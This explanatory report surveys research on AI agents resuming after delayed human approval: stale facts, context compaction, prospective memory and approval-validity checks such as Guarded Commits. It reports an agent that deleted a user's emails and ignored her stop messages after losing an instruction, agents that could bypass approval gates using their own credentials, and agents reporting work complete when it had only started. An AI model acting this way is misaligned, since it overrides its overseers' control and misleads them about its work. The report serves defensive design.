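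Across all five models, the note reduced errors from 73 to 0 in 123 matched pairs of responses. Putting the date in the question reduced them from 71 to 28 in 118 pairs, and inserting the clock result reduced them from 73 to 32 in 124. So a harness that resumes a run should work out what the date means for the plan, not just provide a clock. There were also no errors in 69 responses when the user asked for an answer as of a named date after the event. Perhaps models use a date more reliably when it is part of the request than when it is elsewhere in the context.

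The note also led some models to assume that the event had taken place, although nothing in the records showed that it had. Of the 189 responses that followed the note, 102 used wording associated with that assumption. This count comes from a word search and includes hedged mentions, so the true number of false assumptions is lower. The mistake could still be serious in a long-running task. An agent told on Monday that Saturday's maintenance window has closed might move on to the next step as if the migration script had run. The harness should report both that the window has closed and that the script has not run.

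Only five models were tested, and they differ widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are versions of the same product, yet one was wrong in 84% of responses and the other in none, so a developer can apparently remove the fault between releases. Individual answers also vary, and when Su and colleagues repeated 48 of their cases, the verdict stayed the same in only 35.

### Rules that apply after a certain time

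*Before You Continue* (2026) found a similar gap with 13 models, some of them stronger. In one case, a user was due to have a tooth extracted under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant had explained that clear fluids were allowed until two hours before. At 10:05, 35 minutes after the cut-off, the user asked whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips, and Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

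When the researchers asked directly how much time had passed, the models were right 92.4% of the time. When the user asked an ordinary question instead, they caught only 30.5% of the violations. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9%, well ahead of Kimi K3 with 47.8%, and GPT-4o mini caught 0.1%. Opus 5 also gave the most false alarms, in 7% of the cases where the rule allowed the action. For an agent about to alter a live database, catching more violations would be worth the extra false alarms.

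When the conversation had no timestamps, the models asked how much time had passed in only 3.7% of the cases where it mattered. Developers therefore can't rely on the model to ask for the time if the harness leaves it out.

The 30.5% is probably not the rate in everyday use, because the researchers chose cases to show differences between models. The comparisons between models are more informative than the average. Automated judges scored the responses, and a human checker agreed with them only moderately on the main set.

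On a separate set of 33 scenarios, the researchers tested whether stating the timing outright helps. With ordinary timestamps, the models caught 33.2% of the violations. When the system prompt stated the current time and how long ago the earlier event happened, they caught 62.6%. This fixed fewer than half of the misses, whereas Su and colleagues' note fixed all of them. In TicToc, stating the elapsed time improved the score by at most 4 percentage points over plain timestamps.

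These results are compatible if performance depends on how much the model still has to work out. Su and colleagues' note gave the model the conclusion that the event date had passed. In the tooth extraction case, the model has to remember a rule from earlier in the conversation and compare it with the time. In TicToc, no message contains a rule, so the model has to judge how quickly hotel prices or train delays change.

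For the migration, this task would be hardest for the model if the harness reported only that 64 hours had passed, and easiest if it reported that Saturday's maintenance window had closed. The harness can tell from the clock alone that the window has closed, because the window has a fixed end, but it would have to read the tables to check whether their layout has changed.

### Changes that nobody announces

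*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests a case closer to the colleague's edit on Saturday, in which a fact changes after the agent has read it. Agents had to book a clinic appointment using an email account, a calendar and a booking site. After the agent has seen the clinic session's location, it changes without announcement. The old page remains available and now shows the new location.

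Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. With a reminder to verify the details and a link to the page, it succeeded in 2 of 16. When the confirmation page displayed the current location, it succeeded in 15 of 16. The reminder mostly failed, much like the general warnings about change in TicToc and in Jiang and colleagues' test of browser agents.

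In a second task, the agent approves insurance claims. The right amount is the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit, and the limit changes after the agent has read it. If a claim is for $1,200 with a deductible of $200, and the limit falls from $900 to $700, the agent should approve $700. Opus 5 reread the policy unprompted and succeeded in all 10 attempts. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, and in 9 of 10 when the page displayed the current policy, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for all their tests.

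The same model therefore rechecked every time in one task and almost never in another. Kadu and colleagues warn against pooling the two tasks because their conditions differ. The model may have behaved differently because checking the limit is an obvious part of approving a claim, while a clinic's location seems settled once the agent has read it. If so, a table layout is more like the location, and an agent with a good record on one kind of task could still run the old script.

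Sometimes the agent already has the new information but must recognize that it affects the plan. An agent that kept working over the weekend might read a colleague's message about a new billing system without connecting it to the migration. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work, then months later says they have broken a leg. The two remarks can be far apart, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

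Each scenario has three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that depends on the fact, such as one for a plan for this week's commute. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall. When both remarks were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, it got 92% of the direct questions right, 71% of the ordinary requests and only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact still held. When the connection was indirect, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

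The questions that take the old fact for granted are the most relevant to approvals. An approver who writes "Approved, go ahead with the migration" is assuming that the migration still makes sense, and has the authority to decide. A model that accepts a user's assumption about a bike may well do the same when an approver makes one about a database.

Some of the indirect scenarios are debatable, which probably lowers the scores. In one, a user who has said they live in Portland later finds a scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but a reasonable person might guess that they were on holiday.

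Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks each new message against older memories and marks those that no longer hold. With the weak model GPT-4o mini, the system raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%. On questions that assumed the old fact was still true, it got 78% right for direct conflicts and 75% for indirect ones, while GPT-4o mini alone had got none right. On ordinary requests it got only 32% and 43%, worse than Gemini without the system. Marking a fact as outdated evidently doesn't ensure that the model takes the change into account.

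### Expiry times that a program can check

Links and tokens with a fixed lifetime should be easier, since the agent can know in advance when they will expire. ContractBench, by Wang and colleagues, tests how agents handle them in 33 tasks that run on a simulated clock. In one task, an agent has to download three files through links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that leaves the 10-second link until last reaches it after 16 seconds, when it has already expired. The best of 38 models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of its runs.

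That figure only partly reflects how models handle time, because most of the tasks also require the agent to copy long codes exactly, and one wrong character counts as a failure. Later versions didn't always do better. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in about 75%. GPT-5.1's drop came mainly from copying errors.

Wang and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs with a hint that named the mistake. It succeeded in 8 with the hint and in 6 without one, a difference too small to mean much. The hints didn't fix the timing failures, because an agent that learns it waited too long still doesn't know what to do next. The researchers recommend that services provide expiry times in a form that software can read.

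*ChronoState*, by Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), shows that training can greatly improve a small model's performance on decisions like these. The model reads a short description, such as a stored result that stays valid for an hour, and must choose the right action for the time elapsed, such as using the result or fetching a new one. Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly about 37% of the time, whether or not the text included the elapsed time. After training with the elapsed time in the text, it chose correctly 98.9% of the time.

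The researchers were mainly interested in another method, which feeds the elapsed time directly into the model's internal calculations instead of writing it in the context. This reached 93% after training. Nobody can alter the time by inserting text, but the model relied on the hidden signal almost completely. When the researchers supplied the wrong time, it usually chose the action that would have been right for that time. It also reached only 51% on quota resets, a kind of rule it had encountered in training only in combination with others.

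An ordinary program that applied the rules got 100%, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend using code for such simple checks. On Monday, the harness can compare the token's expiry time with the clock before it calls the model. The harness needs the model for questions that no rule covers, such as whether the new column makes Friday's script unsafe.

### No direct test of a late approval

No published experiment appears to test whether a model notices that things have changed when it resumes after a person's approval. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests resumption after approval, but it examines the harness. In one setup, the resumed run repeated an edit it had already made, and the duplicate stopped the project from compiling. Repeated actions like this can occur however well the model keeps track of time.

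The other experiments apply only partly to approvals. Su and colleagues used invented conversations in Chinese and mostly cheaper models. Their assistant gave advice about an evening, whereas the agent in the Friday case is about to change a database, and a model may take more care when an action has consequences. None of the experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026, and the results for Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suggest that better models make these mistakes less often.

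An approval could be harder in other ways. Su and colleagues' users asked about "tonight", which prompted most of the models to check the clock, but an approval need not mention time. The models in these tests also had to answer an open question, which gave them a chance to reconsider, and a resumed agent may not get that chance. In the simplest design, the harness runs the stored call before it calls the model again, so even a model that judges time well can't prevent the damage.

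A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could save a run when it asks for approval, then resume it after one minute or after 64 hours, with the tables changed in half of the cases. They could give some runs only the word "approved", others the approval with a date, and others a note about which deadlines have passed. The cases with unchanged tables would show how often the model refuses or asks again unnecessarily. A model can mention a change in its reasoning and then ignore it in its answer, so the researchers would have to score the script the agent runs, not what it writes about the script beforehand.

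## Does carrying on during the wait harm the agent's reasoning?

Recent measurements suggest that carrying on during the wait does some harm. An agent that works through the weekend has a longer context by Monday than one that pauses, and the approver's answer arrives while it is working on something else. Newer models handle long contexts much better than older ones did, but agents can still lose a condition when the harness shortens the context, and they often fail to return to a task they have put aside.

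### Longer contexts

Context rot is the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes a 2025 study of coding agents in which performance fell faster and faster as conversations got longer. The agents reread files they had already processed, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries, which made the context longer.

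Such observations don't show that a longer context itself harms reasoning, because a longer run also has more steps that can go wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing an ordinary context with a padded one and a compressed one, on tasks of increasing length. Each time task length doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the ordinary context, 33% with the padded one and 50% with the compressed one. The difference between the ordinary and padded contexts could be due to chance.

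These rates compound as tasks get longer. If an agent succeeded 80% of the time on the shortest tasks, four doublings would reduce that to 41% at the ordinary rate and 20% at the compressed rate.

This is fairly good news for an agent that keeps working. Documentation written over the weekend adds text, but the migration doesn't depend on it, so it resembles padding more than extra steps. Padded runs did worse than ordinary ones at every length, but padding did not make the decline steeper.

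A newer model performed better with a longer context. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens, on 42 tasks over 12 hours. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after 2 hours and 4.4 points higher after 12, although both could keep notes in files. No published measurement of this kind appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

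Success on whole tasks can hide a model's failure to use facts it remembers. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of tests on the same conversation. In one example, a user mentions that their cello is in the trunk of the taxi, talks about other things and then says they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. In the paired test, the user asks where the cello is.

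With up to 100,000 tokens of context, GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions, but the rate at which it gave reminders unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40%. So an agent that learned on Friday that the billing department needs a certain column would probably say so on Monday if asked. If nobody asks, it might write a revised script that deletes the column.

Newer models have reduced this problem but not removed it. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations from about 2,500 tokens to 40,000, GPT-4.1 gave 37% of the reminders that were due, down from 55%. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave 85%, down from 95%.

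### What compaction can lose

A harness usually compacts the context when it is nearly full or at fixed intervals, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). Neither rule depends on what the context contains, so compaction can happen while a request is pending. If the summary leaves out a condition, such as "only after the backup has finished", later summaries can't restore it, because the harness makes them from the earlier one.

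The number of compactions depends on how much the agent does during the wait. Suppose an agent starts with 50,000 tokens on Friday at 17:00, adds 50,000 an hour, and each compaction shrinks its context to 20,000. By Monday at 09:00, it would compact 17 times with a 200,000-token context window and 3 times with a million-token window. If each summary had a 99% chance of keeping a given condition, the condition would have an 84% chance of surviving the weekend with the smaller window and a 97% chance with the larger one. A paused agent adds nothing to its context, so it doesn't need to compact.

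The best-known example of a lost instruction comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she connected her email to OpenClaw, a personal agent that ran on her Mac mini. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

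The agent then started to delete Yue's old emails. She told it from her phone not to, then twice more to stop, all within about three minutes. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Kate Crawford, a research professor, told a trade fair audience that it had deleted the whole inbox (Fortune, 2026). The commands in Yue's screenshot targeted emails from before 15 February that were not on a list to keep. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

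The explanation is also Yue's own, and it may be incomplete. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't worked this part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages, since she sent them after the agent's deletions began. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished what it was doing.

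Whatever the full cause, the instruction to ask first seems to have existed only as text in the context. An approval gate in the harness would have stopped the first deletion regardless of what the summary left out. Similarly, compaction can't make a gated migration run without approval.

But a gate protects only the action itself. After an incomplete summary, the agent could forget its request and submit it again, or forget that the approver wanted to see a test result first. The harness can prevent this by keeping open requests and their conditions in a separate list and adding that list to the context after every compaction.

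### Remembering a request that is still open

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at a later time or when a certain event occurs. An agent that keeps working while it waits for approval needs this kind of memory, whereas a paused agent hardly does, because the human's answer is the next thing it reads. Even if the harness runs the approved migration by itself, the working agent still has to remember the next step, such as releasing the new version of the application.

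*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of prospective memory for agents. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any postponed task is due. Some tasks have a fixed time, such as taking medication at 21:00. Others depend on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The week has 81 tasks that count and 74 decoys.

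The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions that were not due:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

An agent that does 60 of the 81 tasks at the right time, misses 21 and takes 20 actions that were not due scores 120/161, or 75%.

Eight models averaged 60.0% with a plain set-up and 65.1% with the best set-up, which let the agent switch on a regular reminder to check for news. The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%.

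The tasks most like a pending approval were much harder. When the agent learned of a task on one day and had to do it on another, no set-up averaged more than 50%. When someone had changed or rescheduled a task, the best average was 47%. Agents did worst when they had to check a source such as their email to find out that a task was due. With the optional reminder, they did only 10% of these tasks on time.

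This is a strong reason for the harness to put the approver's answer directly into the context. If the answer arrives in an inbox that the agent has to remember to check, the agent may well miss it.

More frequent reminders, sent automatically every 30 simulated minutes, raised the 10% figure only to 15.8%. Agents also took far more actions that were not due, 489 across the eight models compared with 199 for the plain set-up. An agent waiting for approval could make the same kind of mistake by starting the follow-up work before anyone has said yes. A running to-do list cut these mistakes to 134 and raised the average score to 62.8%, though GPT-5.3-Codex did better without it.

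A more detailed list helps more. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) store each pending intention with its goal, the condition for acting on it and the messages that support it. In their example, a user asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved. A later discussion of revisions to the same slides is not an approval, so the agent should keep waiting. When the approval arrives, the agent should share the slides once and remove the intention from the list.

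With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 52% to 76% on Liu and Gabriel's test, and its false alarms fell by more than half. A simple search through earlier messages raised the score to 66%, so much of the gain came from having any memory system at all.

### When the answer comes with another request

The wording of the approver's message also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models return to a task that an interruption had suspended. When the user's last message only signalled that the interruption was over, GPT-4.1 brought up the suspended task in 96% of cases. When the message also contained a new request, it did so in 23% of cases, and never in a 40,000-token context.

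An approver can easily create this situation by writing "Approved. Could you also fix the typo in the weekly report?" The agent may fix the typo and forget the work that was awaiting approval. It helps if the user said at the start that they wanted a reminder. This raised the score from 23% to 73%, but in the long context only from zero to 23%. A harness could avoid the problem by delivering the decision and the new request as separate messages, in that order.

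GPT-5.2 was much more reliable. Across all scenario types, it gave 92% of due reminders when the message contained another request, and 78% in the long context. But it also gave reminders in 56% of the cases where the reason for them no longer applied, for example because the user had already dealt with the problem. An unnecessary reminder does little harm, but an agent could do real damage by acting on an outdated intention.

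Difficult work also seems to make a model more likely to miss earlier conditions. Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen model a maths problem between the original remark and the point where it should give the reminder, and kept all of its reasoning in the context. The model gave about 76% of the reminders after problems that took some 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% after those that took 50,000.

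Length did not fully explain the missed reminders. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave 47% of the reminders after solving the problem and 38% after failing. The researchers conclude that hard problems use up the model's spare capacity, though failed attempts may also leave more confusing text behind. Either way, writing routine documentation during a wait seems safer than working on a difficult bug.

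None of this tests whether the agent still has permission to do what it remembers. *Always-On Agents* points out that the few existing benchmarks measure whether an agent recalls a task, but not whether its permission has lapsed.

### An answer in the middle of a thought

Most harnesses give the model new messages only between steps. But a model may reason for several minutes within one step, and a human's refusal that arrives early could make the rest of that reasoning unnecessary. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use new information that arrives while they are reasoning.

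In one study, researchers gave models maths and programming problems with a detail wrong or missing, stopped them partway through their reasoning, inserted a correction and let them continue. In one problem, a jury awarded scores from 0 to some maximum, and the correction changed the lowest score to 1. Accuracy was up to 60% lower than when models had the right problem from the start, and late corrections did the most harm.

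The main cause was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. Models questioned whether the correction was genuine and carried on with the original problem, even though they had been told to expect updates. When the researchers interrupted models 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors. An agent that doubted a refusal in this way would continue work the approver had just rejected.

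Adding a short text after the correction, written as if the model had confirmed that the correction came from the user, removed the problem on easier maths but helped only partly on competition maths and programming. With this text, models usually needed less reasoning in total than if they had started again.

These tests used single problems rather than long agent runs, and the main results come from openly available models. Companies with closed models don't let outsiders insert text while a model is reasoning, so a harness built on a closed model must either let the current step finish or cancel it.

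An agent's information can also go stale during a single step. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had models play three simple games that kept moving while the model reasoned. An agent that always finished its reasoning before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced once every 32,000 tokens, but only 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. In Snake, for example, the agent planned a turn for a position the snake had already left, and hit a wall. Adding a second, faster model that saw the current state raised the score at the faster game speed to 0.58.

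Training can teach a model to use new observations as it reasons. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model to play Snake under time pressure. At the mildest pressure they compared, adding each new game state to the context while the model reasoned raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94. At higher pressures, this helped little until they also increased the pressure gradually during training, which brought the scores to 0.90 and 0.85. The trouble Wu and colleagues found with updates may therefore partly reflect a lack of such training.

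### Deadlines that don't wait

Slow reasoning can also hurt an agent's performance on everyday tasks. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. Its clock keeps running while the model thinks. The harness inserts notifications before each call to the model, and a checker compares every change the agent makes with a human-written solution.

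One group of tasks depends on timing. In an example that closely resembles a pending approval, the agent must ask colleagues who is going to order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 with its longest reasoning had an overall score of 42%, the best of the models tested, but scored 0% on the timing tasks. With minimal reasoning it scored 5% on them, although it was far worse at almost everything else.

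The researchers then repeated the timing tasks with the clock stopped while the model was generating text. GPT-5's success rate rose from 0% to 34%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8% to 27%. The delay caused many of the failures, but both models still failed most of the tasks without it.

The grading may have made the scores too low. *SCLATE* (2026) criticises it for judging these runs at the agent's first message to the user, so an agent that sends a progress report and then finishes on time still fails. This can't easily explain the gain from stopping the clock, unless the agents sent fewer early messages when the clock was stopped. But it makes 0% a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 could meet a deadline.

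Newer agents do better on similar tasks, though the scores aren't comparable. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated home, where they might have to run a device for a set time, check its effect later or cancel a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Fifteen of the tasks had timing requirements. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements in 10 of these tasks, and Codex did so in 8 with GPT-6 Astra and 8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of two tasks is too small to rank the agents, but each missed a timing requirement in at least a third of the tasks.

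The agents often scheduled the right kind of action but didn't achieve the result by the deadline. For example, a device might not be in the required state when the checker ran. An agent that schedules work to follow an approval could make the same mistake and report the migration as complete because it had started the script.

In another task, agents had to assemble toy bricks with a simulated robot arm. In one case, the structure drifted by about 21 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra detected the movement, treated it as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. So an agent that keeps working may detect a change and still act on outdated information.

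### Compared with an agent that stops

None of these experiments compares an agent that pauses with one that keeps working while waiting for the same approval. In the stopped-clock version of Froger and colleagues' test, the world waits for the model, which is closer to the opposite of an agent pausing for approval while the world goes on. The rise from 0% to 34% therefore doesn't show whether pausing for approval helps.

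Researchers have directly measured how a longer context affects an agent in the same scenario. The share of due reminders that GPT-5.2 gave was about 9 percentage points lower when the conversation was 40,000 tokens long. We can infer fairly safely that a paused agent would avoid this loss on Monday, because its context stays as short as it was on Friday.

It is less clear how much an agent gains by being active when something changes. A paused agent can't notice on Saturday that a colleague has edited a table. An agent that keeps working might notice, but the experiments on outdated facts suggest it could read about the change without connecting it to the migration. No one appears to have measured whether the chance of noticing outweighs the drawbacks of the longer context.

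Whether carrying on harms the agent's reasoning probably depends on what it works on. If it spends the weekend on documentation for another product, its context grows and it learns nothing about the tables. If it tests the new application against a fresh copy of the database on Sunday, a missing column will probably cause an error. Both the agent and the approver would then have a reason to recheck the script before Monday's decision, if the harness adds the error to the pending request.

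## How can an approval be kept valid until the action runs?

The approver's decision on Monday refers to the request the agent wrote on Friday, whether the agent paused or kept working over the weekend. To check whether the approval is still valid, the harness needs a record of what the person agreed to and under what conditions, not just the word "approved" next to a request number.

### What an approval should record

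A sound approval has five parts, and leaving out any of them allows a different failure:

| Part | In the Friday case | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The migration script, its settings and the name of the database | The agent changes the script after the approval |
| Evidence shown | The table layout the agent read and the result of a dry run | Nobody can tell later what the approver relied on |
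| Preconditions | The columns the script uses are unchanged and the maintenance window is open | The script runs on tables it was not written for |
| Expiry time | The end of Saturday's maintenance window | A forgotten approval takes effect months later |
| Single use | One run of this script, for this request | A restarted run or another agent repeats the migration |

The harness can often calculate the expiry time from the preconditions. An approval given after Saturday's window closed could not have led to a valid run, so on Monday the approver should have seen an expired request instead of an "approve" button.

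The preconditions are harder to record, because someone has to decide which facts matter, while software can copy the script and the evidence automatically. The agent can propose a list, since it wrote the script, and the approver can add to it.

### Approvals that lapse when something changes

Software teams dealt with stale approvals long before they had agents. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, colleagues review a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, before anyone merges it into a shared branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that GitHub records the exact changes at the moment of approval. If a project has switched on the option to dismiss stale approvals, any later edit to those changes cancels the approval, and nobody can merge until someone approves again. New changes in the code that the pull request builds on can also cancel the approval.

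GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes how the company closed two loopholes. Previously, a user could perform an approved merge on their own computer, add unreviewed changes and upload the result. GitHub now rejects the upload unless it matches the merge GitHub would produce. GitHub also used to add up approvals from separate pull requests with the same commit and target, so code could be merged even if no single pull request had enough approvals. An approval now counts only for the pull request it was submitted on.

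HashiCorp's tool Terraform sets up servers, networks and databases from a written description. Its `plan` command saves a file with the exact operations it would perform, which a person can review before the `apply` command performs them. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing the saved file to `apply` as the approval and doesn't prompt for it again.

Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure, called the state, and gives each new version of it a higher serial number. The plan file contains the serial number of the state it started from. A forum answer, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless this number matches the latest one. HashiCorp's hosted service discards stale plans automatically, and may also discard any plan that nobody confirms within a few weeks, according to *Run modes and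 options*.

Terraform also will not apply a saved plan if someone has upgraded Terraform or one of its plugins since the plan was saved, as HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* explains. An agent's harness with the same rule would catch a Saturday update that turned off the migration tool's automatic backups.

The web has a similar check for single requests. A server can label each version of a record with a tag. A program that wants to change the record sends the tag back in an If-Match header, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. In an example from *412 Precondition Failed*, a program tries to replace an article. If someone has edited the article since the program received the tag, the server returns error 412 and leaves the article unchanged. This prevents what a 2014 web standard edited by Fielding calls the "lost update" problem, where one program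 accidentally overwrites another's work. Servers don't have to support the header, as Thomson (2025) agreed in a mailing-list discussion of the current standard, so a developer should test whether a particular service enforces it.

These checks differ in whether they test the actual system or a record of it. Terraform compares the plan with its own record, so if a colleague changes a server by hand, the serial number stays the same and the plan still passes. An If-Match check is more reliable because the server that holds the data makes the comparison. For the migration, the harness should likewise read the layout from the database itself, not from a description of it.

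### Going ahead without a lock

These checks are based on optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson proposed for databases in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981). Most databases at the time used locks, which block other programs from a record while one program works on it. Kung and Robinson objected that a lock may be necessary only in the worst case. If two programs each work on one record at a time, chosen at random from 1,000, they need a lock only about once in 1,000 transactions.

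Their method has three phases. A program first reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on a private copy. The database then checks whether any of the data the program read has since changed. If not, the database makes the private copy public. Otherwise it discards the copy and the program starts again.

An approval fits the same pattern. The agent reads the tables and drafts the script on Friday, the harness checks for changes on Monday, and the migration is the write. A lock would also have protected the script, but it would have kept colleagues from editing the tables for 64 hours.

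Kung and Robinson also considered transactions that spend a very long time reading. A database can store only a limited history of changes, so if a transaction began before that history starts, the check fails and it must restart. A harness that looks for changes in a database log needs the same rule. If the log covers only the last 24 hours, an empty log doesn't show that Friday's reading still holds.

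The check and the write also have to be one step that no other program can interrupt. Otherwise a change can slip in between them, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' database test. Jurkovikj (2026), in *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, a draft proposal for a web standard, extends this to requests that a server accepts now and carries out later. The server has three options:

- make the change immediately and postpone only its outside effects
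- reserve the current version until the change happens
- compare versions again at the moment of the change.

The agent can't make the change immediately, because the person is still deciding whether to allow it. Reserving the version locks it, which is impractical over a weekend. For a wait that long, the remaining option is to compare the current version with the approved one just before the action runs.

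### Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a general check of this kind for agents. In their main example, a coding agent proposes a change, a reviewer examines it along with the test results, and the irreversible action is the merge. The system writes the decision and the evidence to a ledger, a log that software can add to but not alter. A small program called an adapter stands between the agent and the outside service. It performs the action only if four conditions hold:

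1. **The run went through the right approval gate.** A plan can branch, and each path to the action has its own required gate. An approval from a different path doesn't count.
2. **The rules stayed the same.** The decision has to use the version of the company's policy, and the earlier ledger entries, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. **The action is the approved one.** The adapter computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and compares it with the hash in the ledger. If the approver edited the action, only the edited version can run.
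4. **Any shortcut was legitimate.** The system may reuse an earlier decision if the new situation matches the old one, the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient, and the decision traces back to a person or an authorised rule. It must also write a new record for the reuse. If a rule approves an action automatically, the checks that belong to that rule must pass.

The adapter accepts each decision only once per transaction, which covers single use. None of the four conditions sets an expiry time for a person's decision.

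The design depends on keeping the credential for the action away from the agent. Before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually also held the credential used to perform it. Now an agent may hold that credential while the person reviews the change somewhere else, so the agent can merge without waiting for the decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the credential only to the adapter. For example, the system can create a short-lived token that works for one action on one version of the code, or block the agent's network access to the service so that every request must go through the adapter.

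They note that coding agents such as Claude Code typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials. If the database token in the Friday case were stored in a file the agent could read, the agent could run the migration from the command line, and the ledger would have no record of it.

### What the tests of Guarded Commits found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on artificial plans and old data, but have not compared it with a working approval system. They generated 999 branching plans, some sound and others with a missing gate, the wrong type of gate or a gate that covered only some paths. The checker made no mistakes. This is good evidence that the path check works, but it does not show whether an agent could bypass the adapter.

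They also replayed 271,035 past decisions from public records: 33,056 about code changes by agents, 236,532 about machine translations and 1,447 about writing suggestions. Wherever the records included the approved text, the replay reproduced its hash.

The replay also shows how much work people could save by reusing old decisions. When a situation exactly matched an earlier one, the system reused the earlier decision, and the researchers compared it with the person's actual decision in the new situation. They then added rules that approved some low-risk cases automatically.

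| Type of decision | Reviews avoided by reuse alone | Reviews avoided with rules added | Avoided reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | About 38% |

The last column includes the rules. For code, reuse alone would have avoided only about 300 of the 33,056 reviews, because the same change rarely comes up twice in the same circumstances. A rule for changes that affect only documentation avoided far more reviews, and its decisions rarely differed from the reviewer's. A migration is also likely to be a one-off, so reusing old decisions would not have spared the approver a review on Monday.

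The rule for translations did badly. It approved short passages on low-risk subjects that passed terminology and structure checks, but people had decided differently in about 63% of the cases it added. The checks couldn't detect clumsy phrasing, which translators often fixed. A different decision doesn't always mean the rule was wrong, though, since a translator may polish a sentence that was already acceptable.

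The savings may also be overstated. The public records contain no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so a real system might have rejected some of the reused decisions.

### An unchanged script in a changed world

The migration in the Friday case would still have gone wrong under this design. All four conditions would have held on Monday: the run had gone through the right gate, the policy was the same, the script's hash matched, and nobody had reused an old decision. The adapter would therefore have run Friday's script on a table that a colleague had since changed.

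The ledger contains Friday's table layout exactly as the approver saw it, but none of the conditions compares it with Monday's layout. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their check depends on complete evidence and can't establish that a decision was right. Even complete evidence would not have helped here, because all of it was correct on Friday.

Oddly, the design is stricter about reusing an old decision than about accepting a late answer from a person. To reuse a code review, the system has to compare the current code and test results with the ones the earlier reviewer saw. A harness could apply the same kind of check to every late approval. On Monday, it would collect the evidence again, compare it with what the approver saw, and not run the migration because the table layouts differ.

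### What to do when the answer arrives

This suggests a procedure for resuming a run after a long wait:

1. State how much time has passed and what follows from it, since many models ignore a bare date. For the migration, the note would read: "64 hours have passed since the request. Saturday's maintenance window has closed. The script has not run."
2. Reread each precondition at its source. The layout comes from the database, the window from the maintenance calendar and the agent's permission from the system that manages access.
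3. Compare the results with the approval. Ordinary code can do this for precise conditions, such as a column's name and type. The model can judge the rest.
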